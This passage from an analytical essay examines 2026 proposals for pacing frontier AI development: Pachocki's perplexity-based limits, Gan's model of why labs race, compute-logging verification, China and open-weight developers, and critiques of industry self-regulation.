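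Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers by early August. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Supporting preparation for a slowdown is much easier than slowing down, which helps explain why the leaders of competing companies could sign the same statement. Preparation still matters because inspection methods and international agreements take time to develop. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that without groundwork, companies and governments will be unable to coordinate later or will have to use much worse methods.

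By September, Amodei (2026) was calling for an actual slowdown, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. He did not propose a halt, and he expected progress to "still seem fast".

In November, Amodei followed this with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI developing its own successors), and pacing the frontier in general.

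In OpenAI's November 30 essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, did not give a number at which companies should stop or say who would enforce a limit.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Eight days earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it didn't see in training.

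Suppose a model predicts three tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which multiply to 1/64. A model that chose among four equally likely tokens each time would get the same result, since 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 is also 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the better one, and call it the loss.

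OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) says the company measured them on its internal source code. The first two columns below give the figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them, assuming natural logarithms, into the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token.

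| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms wait for the safety threshold to rise. But Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki named no first limit or starting date.

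Perplexity is a useful measure because companies already track it and it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become too easy. It also captures improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would not account for. If a company learns to get the same result with half the computing, it could double its progress under a computing limit, but a perplexity limit would still stop it at the same score.

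Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't improve when a model reasons before answering, although reasoning makes the model more capable. He also concedes that he doesn't know which abilities will appear at the next level, and that developers may not be testing for them. OpenAI also has little text of this kind that its models haven't seen, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so the curve may be partly an artifact of measurement.

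The biggest problem is that the limit leaves out post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pre-training loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit set slightly below GPT-4's would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved between 2023 and late 2025.

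Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve and discussing the drawbacks of a limit on pre-training. Such a limit would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once they were allowed to continue.

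In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading closed models, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that had reached the limit would put more effort into post-training than they do now.

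Companies would also have to measure perplexity in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, but the companies would still need a shared test text. An independent auditor would probably have to keep that text secret so that nobody could train on it.

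### What drives the companies to race

How much an agreement could achieve depends on why companies go so fast. Gan divides the motive into impatience, harm to others and competition for a prize.

In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe in this period ruins all three labs. Otherwise, a lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value.

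Gan takes the starting numbers from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. If the labs race at full speed, which Gan interprets as spending half their computing on capability research, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% risk of catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative judgments, not measurements.

Waiting reduces the danger because safety knowledge has more time to accumulate. But one more month lowers a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from impatience and about 2.5% from worse odds of winning the prize. The lab counts only a third of the harm its speed causes, because the rest falls on its two rivals. It therefore waits only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25%.

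The general formula for this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, it has these parts:

| Motive | Size, % a month |
|---|---|
| Impatience | 0.25 |
| Harm to the other labs | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.50 |
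| **Total** | **8.25** |

If one rule bound all three labs, none could get ahead, and together they would count all the harm to one another. Only impatience would remain, so they would accept a month's delay for one thirty-third as much safety. Gan calculates the results:

| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
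| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The contest looks dominant partly because of how Gan set up the calculation. The model assumes that racing labs spend half their computing on research, and Gan made the contest strong enough to explain whatever the other motives didn't. The contest's share also depends on the order in which the motives are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the harm to other labs closes only 39%. The average is 65%, or 44% if the initial risk is 25% instead of 75%. If that risk is below about 12%, impatience and harm to others are enough to explain the race. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely therefore has less reason to attribute the race to the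 contest.

The comparison between slowing one lab and slowing all of them doesn't depend on this division. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what an agreement binding every lab would achieve. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public and what the public gains from better AI, so a government can't use it to work out how slow the best pace would be.

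Gan finds that the White House Accord wouldn't slow the race, because it doesn't limit each lab's spending on research. If the accord's audits persuaded every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but the labs would respond to the lower danger by raising their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. The accord could still improve safety, especially if its audits find problems that this model doesn't cover.

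Adding companies generally speeds up development. In the main version of Gan's model, each lab devotes 11% of its computing to capability research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three and 95% when there are four. Adding companies also brings releases forward in Qi's model. According to Gan, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it toward speed. But if every added lab brings the same amount of extra danger, each lab may slow down as others enter, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

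In this model, complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Bostrom feared that openness would make the race closer. His view probably fits real companies better, because they publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Limits, inspectors and penalties

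A company that develops models in secret could agree to a limit and then ignore it. Inspectors therefore need something they can measure, and computing is easier to trace than ideas. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing, including who ran each job, on which chips and for what purpose. Auditors would check the logs, and the company would publish the totals. In one illustration, the share of computing used for capability research falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. The company would still earn money from its chips, which should make a slowdown easier to accept.

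Companies that agreed to slow down would have an incentive to relabel capability research as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that works even when companies change their activities to get around it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. They prefer to exempt some safety work and outside access, but would rather include harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI.

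AI Futures Project also discusses limiting danger instead of speed. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum. Companies could then move faster when they had strong evidence of safety, or agree to use a safer method that was ten times less efficient. But risk estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or hostile government could misuse this system more easily than a limit on computing.

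Inspectors must also find violations quickly, because long secrecy can undermine pacing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The threat of a renewed race is a poor punishment, since the public would suffer too. Alaga and Schuett suggest fines tied to revenue, protection for whistleblowers, and contracts that let cloud providers cut off computing during a pause. Such contracts would have little effect on a company that owns its data centers.

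### China and open-weight developers

An agreement among American companies wouldn't bind their Chinese competitors. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought this concern was overblown. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage those companies from building frontier language models. The last reason now looks weak, since Chinese developers have released the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

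The length of a slowdown matters more now. Given the estimates above of how far open-weight models lag, a pause of a few weeks would probably leave American companies ahead, while a pause of a year could let Chinese developers catch up if they didn't slow down too. Amodei has long warned about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than America's, so he has a particular reason to want other countries included. AI Futures Project recommends replacing domestic pacing with an international system as early as feasible. "Pacing the Frontier" also asked for an international effort but didn't say how to get China to join.

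If a developer publishes a base model's weights, anyone with a suitable text can measure the model's perplexity, as Ivanov's study did. But by then it is too late to prevent the model from spreading, and people who may never have joined an agreement can improve it with post-training. A limit for open-weight developers would therefore have to apply before publication and leave some room for later improvements by others.

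### The case against such agreements

Some critics think the leading companies would use a slowdown to protect their position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal, and he objects to letting the industry police itself.

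Whether an agreement protects the leader depends on what it limits. If every company cuts its research by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead. If the agreement instead sets a maximum capability, the leader reaches it first and has to wait while others catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A perplexity limit caps capability, so it would be a strange way for a leader to preserve its lead. Even under such a limit, the established companies could use the waiting time to win more customers, and a newcomer might struggle to pay for the required audits. Having an independent regulator set the limits would answer Karpf's objection better than assurances about the companies' motives.

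Other critics doubt that anyone could verify a slowdown. Dean and Larsen admit that basic logging is too easy to cheat, but they believe additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to hide their work.

Gan's formula for how long the period lasts helps in judging whether that would be good enough. If the 6% is a share of all a company's computing, a company that claimed to use 20% for capability research could really be using 26% and finish after about 21.9 months instead of 23.5. That would improve its odds against an honest rival by only 13%. Under the much stricter limit of 0.06%, the same hidden 6% would let it finish in 32 months while its rivals took 69, and would multiply its odds by about 16.

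A mild slowdown is therefore much easier to verify than a near halt, but it gains much less time. By the same formula, the cut from 66% to 20% in Dean and Larsen's illustration would lengthen the period by only about seven months. The logs would also not reveal a much more efficient training method that a researcher found with very little computing. Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses little computing as negligible, which is reasonable only if such discoveries are rare or take a lot of computing to test.
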